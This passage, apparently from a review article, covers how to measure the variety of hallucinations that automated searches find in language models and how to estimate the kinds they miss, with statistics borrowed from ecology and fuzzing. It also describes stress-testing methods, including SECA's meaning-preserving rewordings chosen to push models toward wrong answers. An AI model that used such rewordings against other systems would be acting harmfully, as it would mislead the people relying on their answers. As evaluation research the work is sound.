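| Humanities | 0.442 and 0.408 | 0.480 and 0.366 | 0.473 and 0.369 |
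| Social science | 0.530 and 0.530 | 0.523 and 0.551 | 0.486 and 0.563 |
| STEM | 0.445 and 0.333 | 0.442 and 0.250 | 0.437 and 0.280 |

Average coverage is 0.473 for the adaptive search and 0.406 for random questions. But in social science, the adaptive search had lower coverage in two of the three formats and the same coverage in the third. The paper's conclusion that the search mostly maintains or increases coverage fits these figures.

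These coverage figures are weaker evidence of variety than they may seem. A coverage of 0.473 means that 47% of the entities the search didn't select are one link away from an entity it did, not that the search asked about 47% of the entities. The measure also ignores relations. The 831 questions about prime factors that HalluHunter put to Claude 3.5 Haiku would have added many different numbers and their neighbors to S, even though they all asked for the same kind of fact.

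Most importantly, weighted coverage measures the variety of the questions, not of the errors. Coverage would be the same whether a target model got only the questions about atomic mass wrong or made errors across the whole database. A developer could better measure the variety of errors by including only entities from questions the model got wrong, but the count would still ignore relations.

*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) tests programs trained to drive, park or walk in a simulation. It measures the entropy of the starting conditions separately from the entropy of what the program then does. A parking program might hit the same parked car from 20 different starting positions, which would be varied input but only one kind of failure. The equivalent for a language model would be one score for how varied the questions are and another for how varied the errors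 are, including the false answers. AutoBencher's novelty score measures neither, because it depends on how several models rank on a topic.

### Why sets of different sizes mislead

A larger set of errors usually contains more kinds, even if the search that produced it was no more varied. If the developer draws ten errors at random from each of the two sets of 100, the draw from the set dominated by battle dates will contain 1.9 kinds on average, and the draw from the even set 6.7. So if the second search had stopped after ten errors, it would have found about seven kinds, and a plain count would have ranked it below the first search, which found ten kinds in 100 errors. The same objection applies to ProbeLLM's cluster counts, because they rise with the target model's error rate.

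Self-BLEU has the opposite bias. In a larger set, each text has more references to match, so the set tends to look more repetitive. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) deals with this by drawing 100 random subsets of the same size from each set of texts and averaging their Self-BLEU scores. Earlier work used a single subset, which makes the result depend more on which texts happen to be drawn.

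In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) take equal-sized samples from groups of failures. They tested five systems built on language models: one that answers safety-related prompts, two navigation systems that recommend places to drivers, and two that control car functions such as lights and heating. BMW supplied one of the navigation systems and one of the car-control systems. Combining the five systems with different underlying models gave 18 configurations, on which they ran more than a million tests. Only some of the failures resemble hallucinations, such as recommending a restaurant that isn't in the database.

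Sorokin and colleagues' basic search, STELLAR, describes each test as a combination of features, such as the type of venue, its price, the user's politeness and any missing words. It combines and changes the features of tests that were good at causing failures, and a language model turns each new combination into a request. STELLAR-D also rewards a test for being unlike earlier failures, and it regularly replaces some of its weakest tests with random ones. STELLAR-DS draws several random candidates for each replacement and keeps the one least like the earlier failures. For comparison, they ran purely random tests and a method called T-wise, which tries to cover combinations of four features at a time.

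To compare the methods, they pooled the failures that all of them had found, embedded each request together with the system's response, and clustered the embeddings. For each configuration, they took the smallest number of failures any method had found and sampled that many from every method. Coverage is the share of all clusters that appear in a sample, and normalized entropy measures how evenly the sampled failures are spread over the clusters. They repeated the sampling 20 times and averaged the results.

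The table shows the average number of failures per two-hour run on the open-source navigation system, and the coverage and normalized entropy for samples of equal size. The last column is the average coverage over all five systems.

| Method | Failures | Coverage | Normalized entropy | Coverage, all systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STELLAR | 136 | 75% | 88% | 72% |
| STELLAR-D | 89 | 84% | 92% | 77% |
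| STELLAR-DS | 91 | 86% | 92% | 78% |
| T-wise | 48 | 85% | 93% | 73% |
| Random | 50 | 82% | 92% | 78% |

STELLAR found the most failures, but they were the least varied, as one would expect from a search rewarded only for failures. STELLAR-DS found a third fewer failures than STELLAR, but its coverage was 11 percentage points higher. Its failures were about as varied as those from random testing, and it found nearly twice as many. On BMW's car-control system, however, STELLAR-DS and random testing found about the same number of failures. On the safety tests and the open-source car-control system, random testing had higher coverage than any of the three searches.

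Comparing equal-sized samples shows only how varied a method's failures are for a given number of failures. STELLAR's full set of 136 failures could still reach more clusters than the 50 from random testing, and a developer who intends to use every failure also needs to know whether it does.

On both BMW systems, every method averaged at least 94% coverage, so there was little room to tell the methods apart. Even 100% coverage would mean only that a sample included every cluster in the pooled failures, and the pool leaves out any kind of failure that all the methods missed.

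The verdicts were not very reliable for navigation, either. Sorokin and colleagues compared their judging model with people who rated the quality of the navigation responses, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.71. A program separately checked whether the recommended places matched the request, which probably made the overall verdicts more reliable than the judging model's alone. But some of the variety could still come from acceptable responses that were counted as errors.

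### How a score can rise without new findings

Rewording a question is the easiest way to raise most of these scores. If a generator asks for Clara Schumann's birth year in ten very different ways, the results count as varied under Self-BLEU, although the target model has only one fact wrong. Embeddings are better at recognizing paraphrases, but a question hidden in a long story about a concert tour will still be some distance from the plain version. Merging all errors that depend on the same fact before calculating the scores removes this problem. A program can do this when the questions are made from Wikidata triplets.

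False errors are harder to remove. If the nine stray errors in the first set of 100 are all verifier mistakes, the set contains one kind of error rather than ten, even though 91% of its errors are genuine. The effective number is less affected, falling from 1.65 to 1, but it can also be badly wrong. In the earlier example, where verifier mistakes made errors in ten topics look like errors in 85, it would rise from 10 to about 35.

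Nonsense can also raise a diversity score. Zhang and colleagues found that low-quality sentences scored higher for diversity, on average, than good ones on all their measures. A search that rewards a high score may therefore drift towards garbled or ambiguous questions, which a verifier is also most likely to grade wrongly. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi score alongside a separate measure of quality.

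A generator can also find real errors that matter to almost nobody. For example, a model may well be wrong about the number of goals in a village football match in 1931, the house number of a closed post office and the third-longest river on a small island. Because their subjects differ, such errors raise every measure described here. They may still reveal whether the model guesses when it doesn't know. But a developer who wants to protect users could restrict the questions to subjects that people ask about, or weight each error by how often people ask about its subject. AutoBencher's minimum number of page views is a crude version of this.

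Deleting errors can also raise the score. A developer who deletes 90 of the 91 battle dates raises the effective number of kinds from 1.65 to 10 without asking the model another question. The developer may have a good reason to delete near-copies, but the higher score then comes from the editing, not the search.

### What to report with a diversity score

A diversity score is hard to interpret without the number of confirmed errors. If there are too many errors to check by hand, the developer can check a random sample and report the share that was genuine. The number of independent errors also matters. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a study of how researchers classify failures in reasoning, analyzed 2,316 answers from 12 models, but these came from only eight basic problems, repeated with different numbers and in 11 languages.

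In the same paper, "Compositional Collapse" was the most common category of failure in every model, but the paper attributes this mostly to the classifier rather than the models. A report should therefore say whether it groups errors by subject, relation or kind of mistake, and which embedding model and settings produced any clusters.

Even careful grouping leaves room for disagreement. For one configuration of BMW's car-control system, a specialist reviewed Sorokin and colleagues' clusters and recommended merging related ones, which left six types of failure. One type was changing something the user hadn't mentioned, and another was confirming a change that hadn't happened. The examples for these two types have the same response and seem to come from the same exchange. In the longer version of that exchange, the user complains that the windows are open and the headlights are on, so closing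 the windows was arguably part of the request.

The report should also give the sample size and the number of errors per question. The table gives an invented example for two searches, with errors grouped by topic. The last two rows are averages over random samples of 50 confirmed errors.

| | Search A | Search B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions asked | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors reported by the verifier | 298 | 159 |
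| Errors confirmed by hand | 200 | 60 |
| Topics per 50 errors | 10 | 29 |
| Effective number of topics per 50 errors | 9 | 28 |

Search A found more than three times as many real errors as search B, but search B found errors in about three times as many topics. Search A is more useful for retraining the model on its weak topics, and search B for choosing what to investigate next.

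## Estimating how many kinds of error remain unfound

Search B found errors in more topics than search A, but neither result shows how many topics with errors both searches missed. Ecologists face the same difficulty, because no survey catches every species. In the early 1940s Alexander Steven Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, wondered how many new species he would find in another two. Statisticians call estimating this number the unseen-species problem. In a search for hallucinations, each error corresponds to a butterfly and each kind of error to a species.

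### Kinds seen only once

A species that Corbet caught only once could easily have escaped. If a collection has many such species, probably many others, about as rare, did escape. The species he caught hundreds of times don't help estimate how many he missed, because he was almost certain to catch them.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good turned this idea into a formula while working on codes at Bletchley Park, and Good published it in 1953, as Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025), in *Besting Good–Turing*, recount. If a search has found n errors, and f_1 kinds have appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next error is of a new kind is

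f_1 / n.

This works because each error can be treated as if it were the last one found. It would have been new only if none of the others were of the same kind, which is true of f_1 errors out of n. If the errors are random draws, the next one should be new about as often. The estimate is very slightly too high on average, because each error is compared with n − 1 others instead of n. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) cites a bound that puts this bias below one percentage point for 200 errors.

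Suppose a search has found 200 errors of 60 kinds, 24 of which were seen only once. The chance that the next error is of a new kind is about 24/200, or 12%. If the target model gets 2% of questions wrong, the next question has a 0.24% chance of exposing a new kind, so finding one would take about 400 questions on average.

A standard approximation gives the 12% estimate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 19%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds however common or rare the kinds are, but with 200 errors it only places the estimate within 36 percentage points of the truth, at 95% confidence. Narrowing that to five points would take about 10,000 errors.

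### A minimum for the total

The chance of finding a new kind doesn't determine how many kinds are left. The missing 12% could consist of 24 kinds that each make up 0.5% of errors, or 1,200 kinds that each make up 0.01%. For this reason the statistician Anne Chao proposed estimating only a lower bound. Her formula, now called Chao1, is

S = S_obs + ((n − 1) / n) × f_1² / (2 f_2),

where S_obs is the number of kinds found and f_2 is the number seen exactly twice.

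Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, give a short derivation of f_0, the number of unseen kinds, from f_1 and f_2, the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. It assumes that all kinds are equally common and that each appears λ times on average in a set of this size. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, f_0, f_1 and f_2 are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. So f_1 / f_0 and 2 f_2 / f_1 should both be about λ, which makes f_0 about f_1² / (2 f_2). If some kinds are rarer than others, the expected number of unseen kinds is higher than this.

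In the example, λ is 2 × 12/24 = 1, so there are about 24 unseen kinds and at least about 84 in total. If those 24 kinds each made up 0.5% of errors, another 200 errors would reveal about 15 of them.

Other formulas give different totals from the same counts. Dividing the 60 known kinds by the 88% chance that the next error is of a known kind gives 68. The second-order jackknife, S_obs + 2f_1 − f_2, gives 96. Schmitz and Rahmann found that the most accurate method depended on how common the different species were, and that simple formulas tended to underestimate the total when some species were much more common than others. This is probably true of kinds of hallucination, so 84 is better read as a minimum than as a best guess.

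### Comparing two searches

A developer can also run two independent searches and see how much they overlap. Suppose the first finds 40 kinds of error, the second finds 30, and 12 are the same. The second search found 12 of the first search's 40 kinds, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the kinds that exist, its 30 kinds imply a total of

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the searches found 58 kinds, so about 42 remain.

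Epidemiologists use this method to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from both of two registers. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a version adjusted for small samples, which gives 97 here, with a 95% confidence interval of 65 to 129. It assumes that the population doesn't change, that researchers can match the cases reliably, that the registers are independent, and that every case is equally likely to enter each register.

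Searches for hallucinations will usually break the last two assumptions. Suppose there are 200 kinds of error, 50 easy to find and 150 hard, and each search finds 60% of the easy kinds and 5% of the hard ones. Each search then finds about 38 kinds, and they share about 18, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is 77 kinds instead of 200. If both searches take their facts from the English Wikipedia, any kind of error that occurs only with facts outside it will be missing from both lists and the estimate.

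The same bias affects medical registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reports that the doctors who record a diagnosis in the French hospital database often report the same case to other registers. The lists then overlap too much, which makes the estimated total too low. The review recommends using at least three sources, because two aren't enough to test whether the lists are independent. For hallucinations, a third search might use a different question generator and a different source of facts.

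Poor matching, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. If one search labels a kind of error "birth years of composers' relatives" and the other labels it "dates in musicians' lives", a program may not match the two labels. Missing four of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 150.

### When the search chooses its own questions

Good-Turing and Chao1 both assume random draws, but an adaptive search chooses questions based on earlier errors. In the earlier set of 100 errors, 91 were wrong battle dates and nine other kinds appeared once each, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next error is a new kind is 9%. If the search finds 900 more wrong battle dates, the estimate drops to 0.9%, although the developer has learned nothing more about medicine or tax law. The lower estimate is a reasonable forecast for this search's next error, but not for errors on other questions.

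Following up on errors also distorts the counts. Suppose the search that found 60 kinds is continued on 12 of the 24 kinds found only once, and turns up one more error of each. Now 12 kinds have been found once and 24 have been found twice. The estimated chance that the next error is a new kind falls from 12% to 5.7%, and Chao1 falls from 84 to 63, even though the search has not covered any new areas.

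A search that rewards novelty can have the opposite problem, because it avoids repeating the kinds it has already found. If an archive stores one error per cell and each cell counts as a kind, every kind appears exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is always 100%. To use these formulas, a developer therefore needs a record of every error, including those the archive discarded.

### False singletons

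The estimates also depend on the rule for grouping errors. Of the six invented errors in the earlier table, four each concern an entity that no other error concerns, so the estimated chance that the next error concerns a new entity is 67%. Grouping the same errors by kind of mistake gives two kinds with at least two errors each, so the estimated chance that the next error is of a new kind is zero.

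Overly fine grouping creates many kinds with a single member. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups language models' outputs in a way that keeps some paraphrases separate, so it treats its estimates of how much remains unseen as upper bounds. HDBSCAN causes a different problem because it normally forms no clusters of one or two errors. With Huang and colleagues' clusters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the estimated chance of a new kind would be zero if the developer ignored unclustered errors, and 51% if the developer counted each one as its own kind.

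Verifier mistakes often look like rare kinds of error. If six of the 24 kinds seen once were correct answers, removing them would lower Chao1 from 84 to 67. Biologists have the same problem when errors in reading DNA look like new species. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* proposes estimating the true number of species seen once instead of using the observed count. A developer can more easily recheck those 24 errors by hand.

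### Estimates from software testing

Software testers have studied these problems more closely. A fuzzer is a program that generates huge numbers of inputs for another program, usually to find bugs. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) proposed treating each input as an individual animal and each bug, or each path through the program's code, as a species. Böhme ran an adaptive fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that ecologists' estimates were reasonably accurate.

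Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimates designed for random testing substantially understate the remaining risk when the fuzzer is adaptive. An engineer who relied on them might end a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

*Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) tested seven formulas for estimating how many basic blocks, which are short stretches of code, a fuzzer could ever reach. The formulas included a version of Chao's and two jackknives. The table compares the highest of the seven estimates after one day with the number of blocks the fuzzer had reached after a week.

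| Program | Blocks reached after one day | Highest estimate of the total after one day | Blocks reached after one week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 7,068 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 3,105 | 3,056 |

For five of the six programs, the fuzzer passed even the highest estimate within the week. Adaptive choice can't be the only cause, because the estimates were also unreliable when Liyanage and colleagues simulated random sampling from the week's results, until the sample reached about a tenth of the size needed to find everything. The many very rare blocks probably made the problem worse, and rare kinds of hallucination could do the same.

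A flat curve doesn't prove that a search has finished, either. The same researchers plotted the code reached by 11 fuzzers on 32 programs over seven days. On a logarithmic time scale, where each step to the right means ten times as much testing, the curve levelled off for only one program. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest a similar plot for language models, made by repeatedly drawing samples of different sizes from one set of failures and counting the kinds in each. SEA's plateau is in the error rate, not the number of kinds.

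Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, offer a partial correction for adaptive searches. They shuffle the order of the results within each of many stretches of a campaign, which simulates random testing with the same overall results. They then estimate the rate of new discoveries in each shuffled stretch and extrapolate the trend. For four of five programs, this cut the prediction error at least tenfold compared with the standard method. A developer could do the same with a log of errors to decide whether a search is worth continuing, though the prediction would cover only what that search will find.

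Another proposal is to delay the estimate until as many species have been seen once as twice, because the adaptive bias should be small by then. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) presents a plan to test this rule by comparing adaptive and random fuzzers. The rule looks risky for hallucinations. In the example where the search followed up 12 kinds, the follow-up alone made kinds seen twice outnumber kinds seen once.

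### A random sample as a check

The simplest remedy is to ask the model a separate set of questions, drawn at random from a defined source such as all the usable facts in Wikidata or a log of real users' questions. Good-Turing and Chao1 then apply to the errors in that sample, provided the developer doesn't mix in errors from the adaptive search.

The developer can also use the sample to test the adaptive search. Suppose the sample contains 100 confirmed errors from random questions, and 70 belong to kinds the search had already found. From the other 30, the developer can estimate that about 30% of the model's errors on such questions are of kinds the search missed, plus or minus about nine percentage points. This estimate requires no assumption about how the search chose its questions.

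A model that gets 2% of questions wrong would need about 5,000 questions to produce 100 errors. At SEA's prices, those questions would cost roughly $10, and someone would also have to check the errors by hand. The result applies only to the collection the developer sampled from, and the sample will usually miss very rare kinds of error.

### A plateau that depended on the method

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) shows how a search can seem to run out of failures too soon. The paper tests AI agents that handle customer requests, such as changing a flight. The usual method runs the whole conversation several times with a simulated customer. The paper's system, DIVERT, also saves the state of each conversation and has a model pick a point where a different reply from the customer could change what happens. It then generates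 three alternative replies and continues the conversation with the one least similar to the original.

The table shows results for GPT-OSS-120B on airline tasks. A branch is a conversation that DIVERT resumed partway through.

| Full conversations per task | Branches per task | Tasks with at least one failure | Tokens used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 37 | 388,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 40 | 715,000 |
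| 6 | 0 | 40 | 1.1 million |
| 2 | 4 | 43 | 1.0 million |
| 4 | 8 | 46 | 1.9 million |
| 6 | 8 | 46 | 2.3 million |

The number of failing tasks exposed stayed at 40 when the number of full conversations rose from four to six. Two full conversations with four branches exposed three more, using slightly fewer tokens than six full conversations. The plateau at 40 came from the way the simulated customer behaved, so a developer could have wrongly concluded from it that the agent could handle the remaining tasks. With branches, the count levelled off again at 46, and another method might find more.

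The improvement was smaller across airline, retail and telecom tasks, where the number of failing tasks rose from 78 to 81 with 12 conversations per task. These figures are also counts of tasks, not kinds of failure, and few of the failures are likely to be closed-book hallucinations. But the same thing could happen in a search for factual errors if the question generator always phrases its questions the same way.

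### Estimates of what language models know

Researchers have applied these methods to language models, but mostly to count what the models get right. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked models to name mathematical theorems, 20 at a time, and repeated the request 30,000 times for most models. Their method, KnowSum, checks each name against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, merges different names for the same theorem, and uses a refined version of Good-Turing to predict how many more would appear with 100 times as many requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo named more real theorems than GPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189).

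Other work uses the same statistics for different purposes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies Good-Turing to facts that appear once in the training data. *SENECA* (2026) estimates unseen answers to help detect when a model's response is wrong. None of these methods estimates how many kinds of hallucination a search has missed, and there appears to be no published estimate of that number.

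KnowSum could be adapted to estimate something close to the number of kinds of hallucination that remain unfound. It discards invented theorems before counting, but a developer could instead discard the real ones and estimate how many more invented theorems the model would name. The repeated requests are independent, so the assumption of random draws would hold better than in an adaptive search, although names within one list of 20 still affect each other. To estimate kinds of hallucination instead of individual inventions, the developer would also have to group the invented theorems, for example into misnamed real results and complete fabrications.

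## What the errors show about a model's knowledge

Developers usually want to draw conclusions about a model from its errors, such as that its knowledge of economic history is limited or that it has the same weaknesses as an older model. SEA, AutoBencher and ProbeLLM have all led to such conclusions. Some are better supported than others, partly because a model can give a wrong answer even when it has learned the fact.

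### Testing each model on the others' hard questions

Song and colleagues ran SEA separately on eight models, then gave each model the questions SEA had collected for the others. They left out DeepSeek-R1 because of the cost. They report each model's accuracy on each set and the correlation between its results and those of the model the set was made for.

Oddly, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of 0.917 on the questions collected for GPT-4o, but only 0.423 on those collected for GPT-4o-mini. Song and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini may be a distilled version of GPT-4o, meaning a model that OpenAI trained to imitate the larger one.

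But the two figures may differ simply because they come from different questions. Suppose GPT-4o-mini misses every question that GPT-4o misses, and some others. Out of 100 questions collected for GPT-4o, GPT-4o might miss 40, and GPT-4o-mini the same 40 plus four more. The correlation between their right and wrong answers would then be 0.92. Out of 100 questions collected for GPT-4o-mini, the smaller model might miss 40, and GPT-4o only 11 of those. The correlation would then be 0.43. A search for the smaller model's errors would collect many questions that only the larger model can answer.

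The figure of 0.917 still needs explaining, because it means GPT-4o-mini got nearly everything right that GPT-4o got right in that set. Distillation could cause this, but so could similar training data. The lower figure is no higher than the correlations between models from different companies, such as Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, which were between 0.4 and 0.5.

A better test would count how often both models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. If they chose independently among three equally likely wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. Unrelated models also tend to choose some of the same wrong options, so the developer would have to compare the result with the rate for unrelated pairs.

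DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the models tested with SEA, by training a Llama model on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. In Song and colleagues' plot of the errors, the distilled model overlaps with Llama-3.3-70B on history, while DeepSeek-R1 mostly forms its own cluster. A two-dimensional plot is weak evidence, but it suggests that a distilled model can keep the factual gaps of the model it started from instead of taking on its teacher's. The correlation between DeepSeek-R1 and the distilled model would have been the most useful one to calculate, but Song and colleagues left DeepSeek-R1 out of that analysis.

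The accuracies can also help developers decide which questions to check. The questions collected for DeepSeek-V3 were hard for the other models too, while those collected for the two GPT models were easier. If only one model misses a question, the fault is probably in that model. If every model misses it, the fact may be very obscure, but the question may also be ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer, so developers should check those questions first.

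### Weak subjects

DeepSeek-V3 shared errors about culture and the arts with GPT-4o and o1-mini, and errors about health and natural science with Qwen2.5-72B and the distilled Llama. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 overlapped less with the other models, and both were weak in history and social science, among other areas. The errors by o1-mini came from five of the 13 Wikipedia categories, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that its training differed significantly from that of the other models.

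These concentrations partly reflect where SEA searched. All the searches in this comparison began with the same paragraphs, but each then followed its own model's errors. Suppose a model misses 2,000 of the 5,000 arts questions in a search and 250 of the 500 philosophy questions. It makes eight times as many errors in the arts, although it is worse at philosophy (50% wrong instead of 40%). To compare subjects, a developer needs the model's error rate on questions drawn at random from each subject.

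AutoBencher compares models by rank instead. Li and colleagues describe Gemini Pro's low ranks on Fordism and the Permian extinction as knowledge gaps. The model also fell from sixth to 16th on questions about secret societies. Some models did better than expected, such as OpenChat-3.5, which rose from eighth to second on Fordism.

Ranks can exaggerate small differences, though. On AutoBencher's economics questions, the models' accuracies were on average 2.6 percentage points from the mean. That is 13 answers in a set of 500, so a few answers could move a model several places in the ranking.

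Some of the questions are also poor tests of knowledge. One asks for a byproduct of Henry Ford's decision to raise wages. The reference answer is that his workers could afford to become customers, but "lower staff turnover" would also be right. Another question, about carbon isotopes before the Permian extinction, is barely grammatical. The crowdworkers' questions are therefore better evidence, and they confirmed only the weakness on Fordism.

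### Successive versions of a model

Huang and colleagues used ProbeLLM to compare successive models from OpenAI and from the French company Mistral. They conclude that as models improve, their failures fall into fewer, tighter clusters in more specialized subjects. OpenAI's models fit this description, although most of the drop in the number of clusters could come from the models making fewer errors, and Mistral's models fit it badly. The last column again assumes 100 questions for each of four benchmarks.

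| Target model | Released | Error rate | Clusters | Clusters per 100 errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | September 2023 | 81% | 16 | 5.0 |
| Mistral-7B | May 2024 | 78% | 20 | 6.5 |
| Ministral-8B | October 2024 | 74% | 19 | 6.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | December 2025 | 57% | 16 | 7.0 |

The error rate fell by 24 percentage points, but the newest model had as many clusters as the oldest. For a given number of errors, the newest model's failures were therefore more varied, at least by this measure. The Mistral comparison is arguably fairer than the OpenAI one because all four Mistral models are about the same size. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' sizes, so some of their improvement may come from size alone.

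Huang and colleagues illustrate specialization with a cluster of GPT-5.2's errors about hyperfine splitting, a pattern in the spectra of unpaired electrons. But ProbeLLM generated different questions for each model, so it isn't clear whether earlier models would have failed on this subject too. Asking all the models the same questions, as Song and colleagues did, would show which weaknesses a new model has lost and which it has kept or acquired.

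### Four reasons for a wrong answer

Take the earlier example of a model that gives Clara Schumann's birthplace as Zwickau, where her husband was born, instead of Leipzig. The error could have at least four causes:

- The model never learned where she was born, and guessed.
- It learned something false, perhaps from a web page that mixed up the couple.
- It learned the right answer but didn't recall it this time.
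- The wording misled it, for example by calling her "Robert Schumann's wife" and so bringing up his birthplace.

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) tried to separate some of these causes by searching training data. They collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models and used automatic verifiers to find false claims in them. They then searched large collections of text for the relevant facts and sorted the errors into three types. In a Type A error, the correct fact was in the data. In a Type B error, the data contained a false version, or a true statement that the model took out of context. In a Type C error, the data contained neither. An error can be both Type A and Type B, because the internet often contains both a fact and its contradiction.

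The mix of types depended on the task. When Llama models named the wrong university for a US senator, the right one was usually in the data (Type A). When models wrote programs that relied on software packages missing from the official index, the packages' names were often in the data (Type B). The share found there ranged from 38% for OLMo to 72% for Llama-3-70B. Ravichander and colleagues read some of the documents containing these names and found that some names referred to a file within one programmer's project, some packages had a different name in the index, and others were out of date.

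This method has serious limits. Of the eight models in the package study, only OLMo has public training data. For the others, Ravichander and colleagues searched public collections that might resemble their training data. Finding a name there also doesn't prove that the model learned it from that source. Some of the invented packages have names like "container" and "my_class", which would appear in almost any large collection of code. A comparison with plausible names that no model had produced would show how many matches to expect by chance.

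A Type A label doesn't show whether the model learned the fact, either. The right university may be in the data without the model having learned it in a usable form. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) instead tests what a model can produce. It classifies each fact by whether the model has encoded it and whether the model can recall it directly, only after reasoning, or not at all. Across 4 million responses from 13 models, it finds that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts in its benchmark, so many of their errors were failures of recall. These failures were more common for obscure facts and for reversed questions, such as asking which composer was born in a certain house instead of where the composer was born.

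If this holds more widely, the best models have learned many of the facts that searches count as "knowledge gaps". But the benchmark's facts may be better known than those in SEA's 28.8 million paragraphs or Wikidata's long lists of minor entities. It is more plausible that a model never learned a fact that appears in one paragraph about a Russian district.

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) similarly separates errors made without the relevant knowledge from errors made despite having it. It finds that the second kind can occur even with mild prompts that contain no false information, so a model can answer a question correctly in one setting and hallucinate in another.

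### When only the wording changes

*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of wording directly. It used 347 multiple-choice questions from MMLU for which every target model had ranked the right option first. One language model reworded the questions, and another checked that the meaning was unchanged. The program kept the rewordings that made a particular wrong option more likely. An attempt counted as a success if the target model chose a wrong option and gave an explanation that a judging model classified as a hallucination. The table shows the share of questions with at least one success in 30 attempts.

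| Target model | Original wording | Reworded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

The models had favored the right answer to all these questions in their original wording, so most of the errors probably don't come from a lack of knowledge. The rewordings that caused errors tended to be longer than the originals and to use a wider range of words.

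Allowing 30 attempts makes the effect look larger than it might be on a single attempt. If every question were equally difficult and every attempt independent, an error rate of only 2.2% per attempt would be enough for Llama-3-3B to fail at least once on 48.2% of the questions. A rate of 5.3% would produce the figure for the reworded questions. The questions surely differ in difficulty, so the real rates are higher.

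Some of the rewordings probably also changed the question's meaning. Two people reviewed a sample of the checking model's decisions, and one agreed with 77% of the rewordings it had accepted, the other with 68%. An "error" on a rewording they rejected might be a correct answer to a different question. For the larger and commercial models, the effect was also smaller in subjects that depend mainly on recall, such as law and philosophy, than in subjects that depend on reasoning. Wording may therefore explain fewer closed-book factual errors than these results suggest.

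A developer can combine these ideas without access to the training data. For each error, the program could test the same fact in several wordings, in both directions, with and without time to reason, and as both an open and a multiple-choice question. If the model gives the right answer more often than guessing would allow, it has probably learned the fact. If it gives the same false answer every time, it may have learned a falsehood, but if the false answers vary, it is probably guessing. These patterns don't prove the cause, since a model can also repeat the same guess, but checking them takes much less work than tracing each error to a document.

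### Facts that appear only once

There is also a mathematical argument that some hallucination follows from the way developers train models. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider a model that has learned to predict text well but has had no further training to make it truthful. They make several simplifying assumptions:

- The training documents are independent draws from a fixed source.
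- Each document contains at most one fact of the kind in question, and none contains a falsehood.
- The facts are arbitrary, so the training data gives no way to work out which unseen statements are true.
- The unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.
- The model writes without a prompt.

The last requirement is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to statements. If a calibrated model writes certain statements with a given probability, real documents contain those statements with the same probability on average.

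Their example of an arbitrary fact is what someone had for lunch, where and why. Suppose the training data is a million posts, each truthfully describing one lunch, and 500,000 lunches appear in exactly one post. By the Good-Turing estimate, about half of all new posts would describe a lunch that isn't in the training data. A calibrated model matches this pattern, so about half of its posts also describe unseen lunches. Almost none of the unseen lunches it could describe really happened, and the model can't distinguish the ones that did, so about half of its posts are false.

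The formal result is that, with a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7 / √n,

where n is the number of documents and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. In the example, M is 0.5 and the last term is 0.007. If there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the third term is 0.0003. A perfectly calibrated model would then hallucinate in at least 49% of its posts.

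Kalai and Vempala say that hallucination is not inevitable, despite their paper's title. A model that only repeated lunches from its training data would never be wrong. But it would be badly calibrated, because it would never describe the new lunches that make up half of real posts, so the bound would fall to about zero. Further training can similarly reduce false statements while making the model less calibrated.

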